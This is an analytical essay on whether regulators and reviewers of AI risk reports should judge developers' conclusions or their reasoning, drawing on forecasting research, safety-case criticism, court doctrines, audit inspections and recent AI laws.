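Experimental evidence suggests that judging people by results can work better than judging their reasoning. In a ten-month forecasting tournament, 1,850 people predicted events such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The organisers gave everyone the same training, then scored some only on accuracy and others only on the quality of their forecasting process. The accuracy group's pooled forecasts averaged 0.28 on an error scale from 0 (perfect) to 2, compared with 0.33 for the process group's, and the accuracy group's lead grew over time. But the process group wrote more persuasive explanations,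 which led other forecasters to change their predictions 10.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the accuracy group.

But about three times a month, those forecasters learned whether they had been right. A regulator of catastrophic risks may never learn whether a developer's conclusion was right, and can only compare it with someone else's estimate. The tournament supports judging people by outcomes, which is different from judging them by whether a reviewer agrees with them.

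### What does it cost to wait for a better document?

A regulator who holds back a safe and useful system until the developer fixes its safety argument also does harm, because people go without the system in the meantime. Some invented figures show how this harm compares with the risk.

Suppose a model would benefit its users by $300 million every three months, and the developer will replace it in two years whatever happens. A reviewer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model has a serious hidden problem. If it does, it has a 10% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe during those two years. The expected loss is 0.001 × 0.1 × $1 trillion, or $100 million.

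Fixing the document would take three months. That delay would shorten the model's use by an eighth, avoiding $12.5 million of the expected loss. If the work has an even chance of exposing the hidden problem, and the developer would then withdraw the model, waiting avoids half of the remaining $87.5 million as well. The total avoided is about $56 million, much less than the $300 million that users would lose from the delay.

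The table gives the expected loss avoided by waiting, for this case and three others.

| Chance of a hidden problem | Fixing the document can't expose it | Fixing the document has an even chance of exposing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $12.5 million | $56 million |
| 1% | $125 million | $563 million |

Waiting is worth $300 million only in the bottom-right case. A regulator shouldn't delay a release over wording, such as Anthropic's omission of "modest" from its account of the staff survey, because restoring a word is very unlikely to expose a hidden problem. Delay makes more sense when there is real doubt about the model and fixing the argument requires a new test.

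These results depend heavily on the figures. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, waiting would also be worthwhile at a 0.1% chance of a hidden problem, provided the work might expose it. The comparison also treats the three-month delay as unavoidable, but the developer could have avoided it by writing a better document before it wanted to release the model. Developers have less reason to prepare early if they know that a regulator will always let a safe model through, whereas those who expect a delay will probably have the document ready next time, so users won't have to wait.

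### Leveson's criticism of safety cases

Grading arguments may also reward people for writing well rather than for making systems safe. Nancy Leveson of MIT, the best-known critic of safety cases, says in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* that people can always find an argument that a system is safe, even if it is dangerous. People who set out to prove a system safe will focus on supporting evidence and interpret it in their favour. She concludes that regulators shouldn't certify systems on the basis of a safety argument.

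If Leveson is right, a good grade may mostly show that the developer is good at writing safety cases. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but spend little time making it safe. The Nimrod's safety case is the standard example, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that Leveson's complaints echo the findings of the inquiry into the Nimrod accident. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) says researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

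But Leveson doesn't propose trusting the conclusion instead. She wants developers to search for ways a system could cause harm and design them out, starting early in development. In a 2014 mailing-list discussion, she wrote that people who have to follow a specific process are not subject to confirmation bias, because they don't choose which information to give the regulator.

Her slides give an example from a US missile defence system. An analysis using her method found so many ways the system could launch a missile by accident that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component was working as intended. A regulator would have missed those scenarios if they had accepted the conclusion "the system is safe" because each component was reliable.

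A required process probably doesn't remove the bias completely either, since someone still has to decide what counts as a hazard and whether a safeguard is good enough. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, an engineer replied to Leveson that some companies present the same case for the same equipment to both kinds of regulator. The engineer saw no systematic bias among assessors who worked with safety cases. That is only one person's impression, but Leveson's view that a fixed process avoids the bias also needs evidence.

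### Do safety cases make systems safer?

Nobody has good evidence on whether safety cases reduce accidents. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, wrote that some industries with safety cases had much higher accident rates, citing offshore oil as an example. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, objected that she gave no source for this and that published North Sea data did not support it. He was not neutral, since he had worked for the British offshore regulator and helped to develop its safety case rules, but he agreed with Leveson that there were few rigorous studies.

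Wilkinson relied mainly on a 2003 review by the Vectra Group of the perceived benefits and disadvantages of those rules. It found good support for the view that the rules helped companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never before thought about their operations in such a structured way. Opinions about the effect on safety culture were mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. The review collected opinions of safety cases, and these opinions are much weaker evidence than a fall in accidents would be.

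*Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, calls the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor" and describes reports of successful projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. Better evidence is hard to get because few safety cases are public, major accidents are rare, and no company wants to pay to assure the same system twice by different methods. Most other safety work has the same problem.

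Habli and colleagues also point out that safety cases are very unlikely to have no effect, since they at least use money that could have paid for other safety work. The useful question is therefore whether they do more good than alternatives such as detailed technical rules. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly think safety cases work, but practitioners have usually put a lot of effort into them.

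If the Vectra review is right, much of the benefit of a safety case comes from having to think the system through. A regulator who ignores the argument gives developers less reason to do that. To counter confirmation bias, Wilkinson proposes that a well-qualified regulator rigorously challenge the safety case. Polished writing alone wouldn't withstand that challenge. For example, better prose would not have answered METR's objections to Anthropic's staff survey.

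But many regulators lack the staff to do this. If they check only that every section is present and clearly written, they will reward the paperwork Leveson complains about. They would then do better to ignore the argument than to rely on their grade for it.

### Developers can avoid criticism by publishing less

A reviewer can only find fault with what a developer has disclosed. If Anthropic had kept the wording of its staff survey secret, METR could not have criticised the answer options. A company that never mentions a training mistake won't get a bad review for it. If reviewers grade published reasoning harshly, developers could therefore learn to publish less.

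Some people who want outsiders to scrutinise system cards argue that a company shouldn't face more hostility for publishing a shoddy system card than for publishing none, because this would hurt the most open companies and encourage them to become less open. It would be most dangerous if the company with the most capable models stopped sharing information.

The proposed remedy is to criticise silence as well. A reviewer who objects to a company's explanation of a training mistake would add that a named rival hasn't disclosed whether it made the same mistake, and that its model could therefore be much more dangerous. The reviewer would then ask the rival to disclose whether it did. This lets reviewers keep criticising bad arguments while making it less attractive to publish nothing.

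The remedy has a drawback. In a 2026 post about outside assessments of AI risk, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research points out that making companies easy to compare puts pressure on them to behave better, but can also give them more to lose by sharing private information with an assessor. A reviewer with private access may therefore lose some of that access by naming rivals. A regulator with legal powers could demand the information, though developers would still decide how candidly to write.

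The worry about disclosure is a good reason to criticise silence too, but a weaker reason to ignore arguments. If nobody grades the reasoning, developers can publish it without penalty but gain nothing by it. Writing out reasons takes work and may reveal secrets to competitors, so many would probably stop.

### A best guess or a penalty?

Shlegeris also says that when a developer withholds information, an assessor must either score the developer on a best guess about the facts or give it a bad score for not providing enough access.

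Under a best-guess score, any developer that is doing surprisingly badly is better off hiding it. Adding a penalty for secrecy gives developers a reason to be open, but then readers can't take the score at face value as a measure of risk. Developers can also discredit the assessor by saying that it obviously doesn't know what is going on, which is especially convincing to their own employees, who know more than the assessor does.

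This happened to AI Lab Watch, a website that scored AI companies on safety. It initially gave Google a low score for security because the company had disclosed little about it. According to Shlegeris, some people at Google DeepMind said this made the site seem less credible or usable to them. They may have thought Google's security was good. If they were right, the score correctly reflected how little Google had disclosed but was misleading about its security.

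A good guess about a company that discloses nothing already includes some penalty for silence. Suppose five companies have true security scores of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and none has disclosed anything. An assessor would guess 6 for each, so the companies that deserve 8 and 10 would gain by disclosing. The average among the silent companies would then be 4, so the company that deserves 6 would gain by disclosing too. That would lower the average to 3, and the company that deserves 4 would follow. Only the worst company would have no reason to disclose, and the assessor could work out its score from its silence.

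Good companies may have innocent reasons for keeping quiet, so an assessor who treated every silence as an admission would sometimes be badly wrong. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, assessors marked Google's answer about its public training datasets "Not disclosed", but noted that Google had cited security as its reason for withholding the details.

A reviewer faces the same choice when the developer's reasons are missing or faulty. METR used its own evidence to give a best guess about Claude Opus 4.6. Barrett and colleagues gave no estimate for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because under Assurance 2.0 a failed argument leaves its claim unsupported. A board of directors can use METR's best guess directly, but a developer that expects one may leave the reviewer to find good reasons. A developer whose claim is judged unsupported is under pressure to find them itself, but employees who have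 seen more evidence than the reviewer may dismiss that judgment, as some people at Google DeepMind did with the security score.

It can be hard to tell which of these problems a document has. After reading a 120-page system card, nostalgebraist wrote in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the best defence of its conclusions was that the company "might have had other reasons" that it never mentioned. A grader who makes a best guess would give the company some credit for that possibility, while one who applies a penalty would give it none.

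If a reviewer deducts more for a bad argument than for a missing one, a developer that suspects its survey is weak can improve its score by deleting the survey, which would leave everyone knowing less. To avoid this, the reviewer has to deduct at least as much for a missing argument as for a bad one. A reviewer can publish both a best guess about the conclusion and a grade for the reasoning, but a regulator still has to decide which to act on.

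### When is the conclusion enough?

Judging by the conclusion alone works well if the reviewer has independent evidence, the regulator is making a single decision, and the margin of safety is large.

Many reviewers have no independent evidence. Shlegeris distinguishes generating facts, for example by testing a model, from analysing evidence that someone else supplied. A reviewer who only analyses the developer's evidence has little other basis for judging the conclusion when the argument fails. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that, without binding commitments or independent oversight, outsiders have a limited basis for judging whether companies' practices are adequate. Even a reviewer with good evidence may be unable to publish it. Shlegeris uses the term "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an insult, for taking in private facts and publishing only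 a conclusion. People who rely on that conclusion have to trust the reviewer instead of the developer.

A decision is single if neither the developer nor the regulator will reuse the argument. Shlegeris separates two questions: whether a developer is handling current risks adequately, and whether it is on track to handle later ones. A reviewer who agrees that today's model is safe has answered only the first. He warns that current risks will probably be inconsequential until shortly before they become severe. Judging whether a developer is prepared for later risks is harder because it requires contentious assumptions about the future, but a regulator who will see the same developer again in six months can't avoid it.

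The margin is large if the risk estimate could be badly wrong without changing the decision. In the example of the three-month delay, the reviewer put the chance of a hidden problem at 0.1%. If fixing the document had a 50% chance of exposing the problem, waiting would be worthwhile once the chance of a hidden problem reached about 0.5%. Few people could estimate that chance to within a factor of five, so the margin is too small to rely on. Margins also tend to shrink as models improve.

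All three conditions might hold for an old, weak model that the public has used for two years and that the developer wants to keep running for one more month. Making the developer correct its original safety report would waste time. Claude Opus 4.6 was a less clear case in May 2026. METR had independent evidence, and the model seemed a long way from fully automating research, though the margin for a dangerous partial speed-up was less certain. But this wasn't a single decision, because Anthropic was due to publish another risk report within months and its models were improving.

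## How do courts and financial auditors treat a right result reached by bad reasoning?

American courts judge some decisions by the result and others by the reasons, depending on who made them. Financial auditors report separately on a company's accounts and on the controls that produced them. Both professions have had decades to learn what goes wrong with these rules, though not all of their experience applies to AI.

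### A tax bill with three explanations

In 1929 a Wisconsin manufacturer paid a shareholder named Gowran a dividend in preferred shares, and about three months later it bought them back for $53,371.50. The tax commissioner decided that Gowran owed another $5,831.67, on the theory that the company had redeemed the shares and so paid him a taxable dividend. The Board of Tax Appeals rejected that theory but upheld the bill, reasoning that the shares themselves were a taxable dividend because they had changed Gowran's stake in the company. An appeals court rejected this too, because Congress had exempted all stock dividends from tax.

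The case ended with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Helvering v. Gowran* (1937). The justices agreed that the dividend was exempt but held that Gowran owed tax on the sale. The shares had cost him nothing, so the whole price was income. The commissioner first made this argument in the appeals court, but the justices could still accept it because a court must uphold a correct decision even if the body below "relied upon a wrong ground or gave a wrong reason". Sending the case back would only have led the Board to make the same decision. Because the argument had come up so late, however, the Court let Gowran apply to present further facts that might answer it.

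The rule makes sense when the reviewer has the authority to settle the question and nobody disputes the facts. The Supreme Court's ruling settled that Gowran owed the tax. A reviewer of an AI risk report can't make a model safe by finding a better argument for its safety. METR replaced Anthropic's argument about Claude Opus 4.6 with its own in May 2026, but METR's argument could have been wrong as well. Gowran's chance to answer is the part of the case most worth copying. People who doubt a reviewer's replacement argument can answer it only if the reviewer sets it out in full, and METR described its own in a few sentences.

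### Why an agency must win on its own reasons

Courts treat government agencies differently. The leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), concerned the reorganisation of a utility holding company. The company's managers needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of securities. While the SEC considered successive plans, the managers paid about $328,000 for 12,407 of the company's 159,269 preferred shares, which would have become stock with a book value of about $1.16 million.

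The SEC accepted that the managers had bought the shares honestly, openly and at a fair price. It still refused to let them convert the shares as other owners could, and required them to give the shares up at cost plus 4% interest. It said this was because courts had long forbidden people in positions of trust to trade in this way. The Supreme Court looked at the same precedents and found no such rule.

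The SEC then made a better argument to the Court, which was that managers control the timing of a reorganisation and that its experience with such cases justified a strict ban on managers' trading during one. The Court thought the SEC might well have the power to impose a ban for that reason. But the Court could not uphold the order on that basis, because the SEC had not given that reason when it made the order.

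Congress had entrusted the SEC, not the courts, to decide what was fair to investors. If judges upheld the order for a policy reason the SEC had not adopted, they would be making the SEC's decision for it. The Court wrote that "a judicial judgment cannot be made to do service for an administrative judgment". It compared this to an appeal that depends on a fact only a jury can decide, which the appeal judges may not decide themselves.

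The Board of Tax Appeals was formally an agency too, but in Gowran's case it had decided a question of law on agreed facts, which judges could do just as well. Agencies making policy are the exception. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* points out that the Supreme Court regularly upholds laws on grounds that Congress never stated.

Justice Hugo Black, dissenting with two others, thought the SEC's reasons were already clear enough. He wrote that the Court could make the SEC "use more words", but he could not see what they would add. He turned out to be partly right. The SEC held a new hearing, where nobody produced new evidence, and reaffirmed its order in February 1945. This time it relied on its own experience and on the statute, and in 1947 the Supreme Court upheld the result, which left the managers where they had been in September 1941.

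Publishing the new reasons was useful because other managers could now see the SEC's objections and challenge them. But a delay of nearly six years would be far too long for an AI model, which its developer will probably have replaced several times by then.

Anthropic, like the SEC, has the authority to decide, but its authority comes from a different source. Its chief executive and a designated officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and METR only comments on it. They can do this because Anthropic owns its models, whereas Congress chose the SEC to protect investors. A regulator with legal power over those models would have no similar reason to leave the decision to the company. Another of the Court's reasons applies better to AI developers. Judges can't review a decision unless they know the grounds for it, and the same is true of someone reviewing a risk report.

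### When sending a decision back looks pointless

Judges often feel sure that an agency will make the same decision again. The Supreme Court considered such a case in *Harry C. Calcutt, III v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2023). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures and supervises banks, had accused Calcutt, the former head of a Michigan bank, of mismanaging the bank's dealings with a borrower. It removed him from office, barred him from banking and imposed $125,000 in penalties. An appeals court found that the FDIC had made two legal errors, but it reviewed the record itself and upheld the penalties because it found that the evidence supported them.

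The Supreme Court reversed this without a dissent. Even the government's lawyer agreed that the case should have gone back to the FDIC, according to Howe on the Court's *Justices rule on challenge to FDIC order* (2023). The FDIC didn't have to punish Calcutt, and it could have chosen a lighter penalty. The Court accepted that judges don't have to send a case back when there is not "the slightest uncertainty" about what the agency will do, but said it had used this exception only in narrow circumstances, such as when the law required that result.

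In practice, lower courts are more forgiving. The law professor Nicholas Bagley wrote in *Chenery in the Trenches*, published in Notice & Comment, that every federal appeals court upholds some flawed decisions when it is confident the agency would decide the same way again. Lawyers call such a flaw a harmless error. Usually the agency got a minor fact wrong. Less often, and more controversially, courts excuse a serious mistake because the remaining evidence is so strong. Bagley conceded that strict review might improve agencies' decisions over time, but complained that the Court had ignored that it also makes them more expensive.

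Anthropic's omission of the word "modest" from its account of the staff survey looks like a harmless error. The fault in the survey's answer options does not look harmless, because without the survey Anthropic would have lost one of its main reasons for the conclusion. A reviewer could excuse that fault only by relying on the remaining evidence, as the appeals court did with Calcutt. Courts have an extra reason to refuse to do this, because an agency may choose a different penalty when it reconsiders. That reason doesn't apply to judging the size of a risk, which is not a matter of choice, but it does apply to deciding whether to accept the risk.

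### The English rule

By contrast, England and Wales have made it easier for a flawed decision to stand. Since 2015, section 31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act 1981 has generally required a court reviewing a public body's decision to refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome for the claimant would not have been substantially different had the body acted properly. Before then, judges refused a remedy on this ground only if the same outcome was more or less inevitable, which is close to the test in *Calcutt*. Courts can still grant a remedy where there is an exceptional public interest in doing so.

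This avoids repeating a decision whose result is hardly in doubt. A judge who saw Calcutt's case as the American appeals court did would probably have had to refuse him a remedy under the English rule.

But the rule depends on what the public body would have done, which may differ from what it should have done. This difference matters more for a company that wants to release a product. Suppose a developer would have declared its model safe whatever its staff survey showed. Errors in the survey then made no difference to the outcome, which under the English rule would be a reason to leave the decision alone. The rule would therefore favor the developers least willing to change their minds. A safety reviewer should find such unwillingness alarming and ask what the developer's confidence was based on.

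A reviewer could instead ask how likely a competent developer, reasoning properly from the same evidence, would have been to reach the same conclusion. This avoids rewarding stubbornness, but the reviewer then has to work out what the evidence shows, and the rule was supposed to avoid much of that work.

### Leaving a badly reasoned decision in force

American courts can also send an agency's decision back for better reasoning while leaving it in force. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, began doing this in the 1970s, according to Slottje in the *Yale Law Journal*. Its best-known explanation of when to do so is in *Allied-Signal v. NRC* (1993).

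Congress had told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to recover all its costs from those it regulates, and to divide those costs "fairly and equitably". The NRC exempted universities and other nonprofit educational institutions from annual fees because they could not pass the cost on to customers. Two companies that had to pay the fees objected. The court doubted the NRC's reason for the exemption and found fault with how the NRC had divided the costs of dealing with low-level radioactive waste. But it left the fees in force while the NRC reconsidered.

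The court weighed two factors in deciding whether to cancel a flawed decision. The first was how serious the flaw was, and therefore how doubtful it was that the agency had chosen correctly. The second was how much disruption would result from cancelling a decision that the agency might later restore. If the court had cancelled the fees, the NRC would have had to refund money that it might never have been able to collect again.

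The court had suggested a better reason for the exemption, that education might benefit society in ways that tuition fees can't capture. The NRC asked for comments on this idea, received little support for it, and "reluctantly" abolished the exemption in July 1993. Cornell and eleven other universities asked it to reconsider. NRC staff visited campuses to see how the research reactors were used, an economist helped analyse more than 200 comments, and the NRC restored the exemption in March 1994. It now argued that new knowledge is a public good, which can be very valuable to society even though its producers can't recover the cost. An NRC official admitted in a letter to a congressman that the court had forced the agency to acknowledge the weakness of its old argument.

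The NRC did change the other decision, on how to divide the waste costs, and eventually gave $2.2 million in refunds and credits to those who had paid too much. The court had sent back both decisions because they were badly reasoned. It was not obvious then that the exemption would turn out to be right for a different reason while the cost division would need changing, since the NRC's first attempt to defend the exemption had failed.

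The D.C. Circuit has done the same with decisions about physical safety. In a case about the Seabrook nuclear power station, it asked the NRC to explain its reasoning on a dispute about an emergency exercise but let the plant keep its operating licences. An NRC memo quotes the court as wanting to avoid an "immensely disruptive interim status quo". In 1990 the court let a coal mine keep using an exemption from a ventilation rule, provided the mine had carbon monoxide detectors, while the government worked on "more reasoned decisionmaking".

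In *Remand Without Reversal*, Wu and Williams (2000) called this practice "an unfortunate habit" and objected that it lets officials defend a decision with reasons they thought of afterwards, although the law requires courts to judge it on the original record. Slottje describes a conflict between disciplining agencies beforehand and avoiding unreasonable results afterwards. An agency that expects its decisions to stay in force has less reason to get the argument right the first time.

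A later case limits the practice. The Army Corps of Engineers had allowed the Dakota Access oil pipeline to cross federal land without first preparing a full environmental impact statement. According to *D.C. Circuit Upholds Vacatur and Remand of Dakota Access Pipeline Easement*, the court asked whether the Corps could justify skipping the statement, not whether it could eventually justify the same permission. The court cancelled the permission but did not order the oil to stop flowing. By the same logic, an AI developer that skipped an important test could not excuse itself by saying the model would probably have passed.

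The two factors in *Allied-Signal* are useful for thinking about a risk report, but reviewers also need to weigh the harm that could occur while a developer improves its document. The NRC could refund the fees it should not have charged, but nobody can undo a catastrophe. A developer who knew that reviewers weighed disruption would also have a reason to release a model before arguing that it is safe, because withdrawing a model that millions of people use is much more disruptive than holding back one that nobody has used yet.

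### Separate opinions on accounts and controls

At most large American listed companies, the auditor gives one opinion on whether the accounts are right and another on whether the company's internal controls over financial reporting are effective. These controls are the routines meant to prevent or catch errors in the accounts. Under the auditing standard AS 2201, a company has a material weakness if there is a reasonable possibility that its controls would fail to prevent or catch a significant error in time. The auditor can find a material weakness even if the accounts contain no significant error.

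Suppose that one employee can both add new suppliers to the payment system and approve payments to them. The employee is honest, so every payment is genuine and the accounts are correct. The auditor can still report a material weakness, because the next employee may not be honest. Under AS 2201, the severity of a weakness depends on what could go wrong, not on whether anything has gone wrong.

In a similar case, Anthropic had no biological classifiers running on its contractors' conversations for eleven months, and it found no clearly concerning misuse. A financial auditor could easily report both facts, and would not excuse the missing control because no such misuse was found.

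A company can still publish its accounts after an adverse opinion on its controls, often with little or no delay. Investors get the auditor's opinions on both the accounts and the controls and can decide how much the weakness worries them. The company has a year to fix it before the auditor next reports.

Auditors can have strong evidence that a company's accounts are right even when its controls are weak, because they can check the accounts without relying on those controls. For example, they can count the stock in a warehouse or ask a bank to confirm a balance. They do more of this checking when the controls are weak. A reviewer of AI risk can test the model but can't count catastrophes that might happen, so the reviewer's opinion that the risk is low will usually be much less certain. Auditors also can't keep a client's books and then audit them, because they would be checking their own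 work. A reviewer would have the same conflict if they gave a developer the missing argument and then graded the developer's next report containing it.

### Audits with "unsupported opinions"

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects auditors' work. Congress created it in 2002, after Enron and WorldCom collapsed. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and read parts of the files. If the auditor did not gather enough evidence for its opinion, the PCAOB lists the audit in Part I.A of a public report, under the heading "Audits with Unsupported Opinions".

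PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) lists three of the 64 Deloitte audits that inspectors examined. In one, Deloitte did not test any controls over the accuracy of the prices a consumer goods company used to record some of its sales. It also used too small a sample in part of its work on revenue, much as the developer with twelve testers did.

The inspectors did not conclude that this company's accounts were wrong. They usually can't tell, because they see only the auditor's files and what the company has published, and have no direct access to its managers or books. They keep a separate category for incorrect opinions, mainly cases where an inspection led a company to correct its accounts or an auditor to withdraw or revise its opinion on controls. None of the three Deloitte audits was in it. That doesn't show that all three sets of accounts were right, and the category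 leaves out corrections unrelated to the inspection.

METR's grading scheme has no equivalent of "unsupported". A reviewer who agrees with the conclusion can't call a fault in the argument critical, whereas a PCAOB inspector can list an audit in Part I.A without deciding whether the accounts are right. The inspector also judges the audit by the evidence the auditor had when it signed the report. By that standard, three months of public experience with Claude Opus 4.6 could not have improved the grade of a risk report that Anthropic published in February.

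After a bad inspection, auditors may have to do the missing work, tell the company that its accounts need changing, or stop people from relying on the old opinion. The PCAOB can discipline a firm that does nothing. Inspectors don't have to guess whether the accounts are right, because someone with better access has to find out. An outside reviewer of an AI company has no power to require this follow-up.

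Inspectors also have detailed standards for how much evidence is enough, developed over decades of similar audits. Nobody has comparable standards for showing that an AI model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The inspections are slow, too; the reports published in August 2026 mostly concerned accounts for 2024. That may be soon enough to improve the next audit of a company that changes little from year to year, but it would be very late for an AI model.

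### Did the audits improve, or did the inspectors soften?

In its 2025 inspections, the PCAOB found unsupported opinions in 5% of the audits it examined at Deloitte and at Ernst & Young, 9% at PricewaterhouseCoopers and 13% at KPMG. These "Big Four" accounting firms had improved quickly. The rates at the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, were 34% and 33% (Flook, 2026, *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*).

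| Share of inspected audits with unsupported opinions | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| Big Four together | 26% | 20% | 8% |

The PCAOB found problems in 39% of the audits it inspected across all firms in 2024, down from nearly half the year before, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025).

Inspectors choose most audits because they look risky, and then concentrate on the riskiest parts, so these figures don't measure how often American audits are bad. In 2025 they picked only 12 of the 64 Deloitte audits they inspected at random, and found no unsupported opinions among those 12. As with the twelve testers, that result would occur about 28% of the time even if one audit in ten had such a fault. The PCAOB warns against comparing its results between firms or years, because the mix of audits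 changes.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) argues that the PCAOB may have become a more lenient inspector. Luck is an unlikely explanation, since a fall as large as Ernst & Young's would happen only about once in 6,000 times if nothing had changed. If the Big Four's earlier trend had continued, their rate would have been 14% if the trend is measured from 2023, or 17% if it is measured from 2022. The PCAOB published a staff study explaining the previous year's improvement but did not explain this much larger one.

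The PCAOB had also been under political attack. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill to abolish it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. The chair was forced out in July 2025, and the number of disciplinary cases fell from 51 to 37 that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). As of September 2026 the PCAOB was still inspecting firms and publishing the results, under a new chair, Demetrios Logothetis.

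Firms see a draft of their inspection report and have 30 days to object. The blog post suggests that some of the Big Four may have persuaded the new board to remove findings, but says that this is speculation. There is some evidence against it. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025) reports that the acting chair in 2025 had already said the rates were coming down again, months before the new members arrived. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors still found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025. But one would also expect high rates outside the largest firms if only those firms had enough influence to get findings removed.

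Outsiders can't settle this because the law keeps the drafts and the firms' objections confidential. The same doubt could arise about AI risk reports if their grades improved from one year to the next. Readers would need to know which objections the reviewer had dropped, and why. METR made this partly possible for Anthropic's sabotage risk report by publishing reviews of two versions of it in March 2026. That report is separate from the one METR reviewed in May 2026.

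## What can regulators and auditors of AI do with such a report?

Several laws and agreements now require someone to judge what AI developers write about risk. Under most of these rules, the test is whether a statement is true or a safeguard works. Only the European rules and Anthropic's own policy directly address the quality of the argument.

### Can a true claim break California's law?

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, bans developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their frontier models. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Only developers with yearly revenue above $500 million face a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it.

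Suppose a large developer has no evidence except its twelve testers, and the true success rate happens to be below one in a thousand. It might publish any of these sentences:

- "Fewer than one amateur in a thousand would succeed." This is true.
- "Twelve amateurs tried, and all of them failed." This is also true.
- "Our testing shows that fewer than one amateur in a thousand would succeed." This is false, because the testing gives good grounds only for rejecting rates above about 22%.

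So a developer with a correct conclusion could still break the law by overstating how well its evidence supports that conclusion. Even the sentence that only gives the figure might mislead, if readers would assume someone had measured it. In *Omnicare*, a 2015 securities case, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can mislead investors if it leaves out important facts about its basis that they would expect to hear. California's courts may or may not read SB 53 the same way.

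The developer would probably reply that its mistake wasn't material, since the risk really was low. That is a fair answer to readers who only want to know whether the model is dangerous. But some readers also want to know how carefully anyone has checked, and the statement misled them about that.

The exception also depends on reasoning, so it protects a developer that reasoned well but turns out to be wrong. A developer may sincerely believe that twelve testers are enough, but the belief is hardly reasonable when anyone with basic statistics could have corrected it. The exception matters only if the statement is false or misleading, so a developer commits no offence by reasoning badly if its conclusion is right and it describes its evidence accurately.

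Legislators added this exception by amendment, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worried that the ban would still encourage companies to say less about risk. But with each new frontier model, large developers have to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far they involved outside evaluators.

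SB 53 sets no quality standard for these assessments, but two of its other provisions could help a reviewer. A developer that redacts a document has to keep the full text for five years, so the state could later check whether a reason missing from the published version was in the original. A large developer also has to follow its own published safety framework or face the same penalty. If it promised in that framework to answer reviewers' objections within 60 days, the Attorney General could enforce the promise.

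### Europe, New York and the White House

In Europe, developers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that signatories must give the European Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks before putting the model on the market. The report must justify accepting the remaining risk and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A bare statement that the risk is low would not be enough, even if true. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the Code's safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

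Under one principle in the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories accept that they will often need state-of-the-art methods, unless they can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk (roughly, large-scale danger) with a less advanced one. On a natural reading, the developer's simpler method has to rule out the risk by itself. A weak method would not meet that standard, even if its conclusion happened to be right or a reviewer had outside evidence for it.

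The Code also covers the people who do the checking. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a developer must make somebody responsible for "risk assurance" and ensure that the people in charge of risk take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to it. A developer that kept reaching right conclusions through bad reasoning would arguably not meet that standard.

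Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

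New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law. It requires transparency reports and prohibits false or misleading statements, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Earlier drafts also required outside audits, but the final law does not (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules under it (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

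At the federal level, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and three other companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor who assesses whether they work, and a board committee that oversees everyone else. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for the controls in place, so an auditor may start work a month before there are standards to audit against. Stan notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

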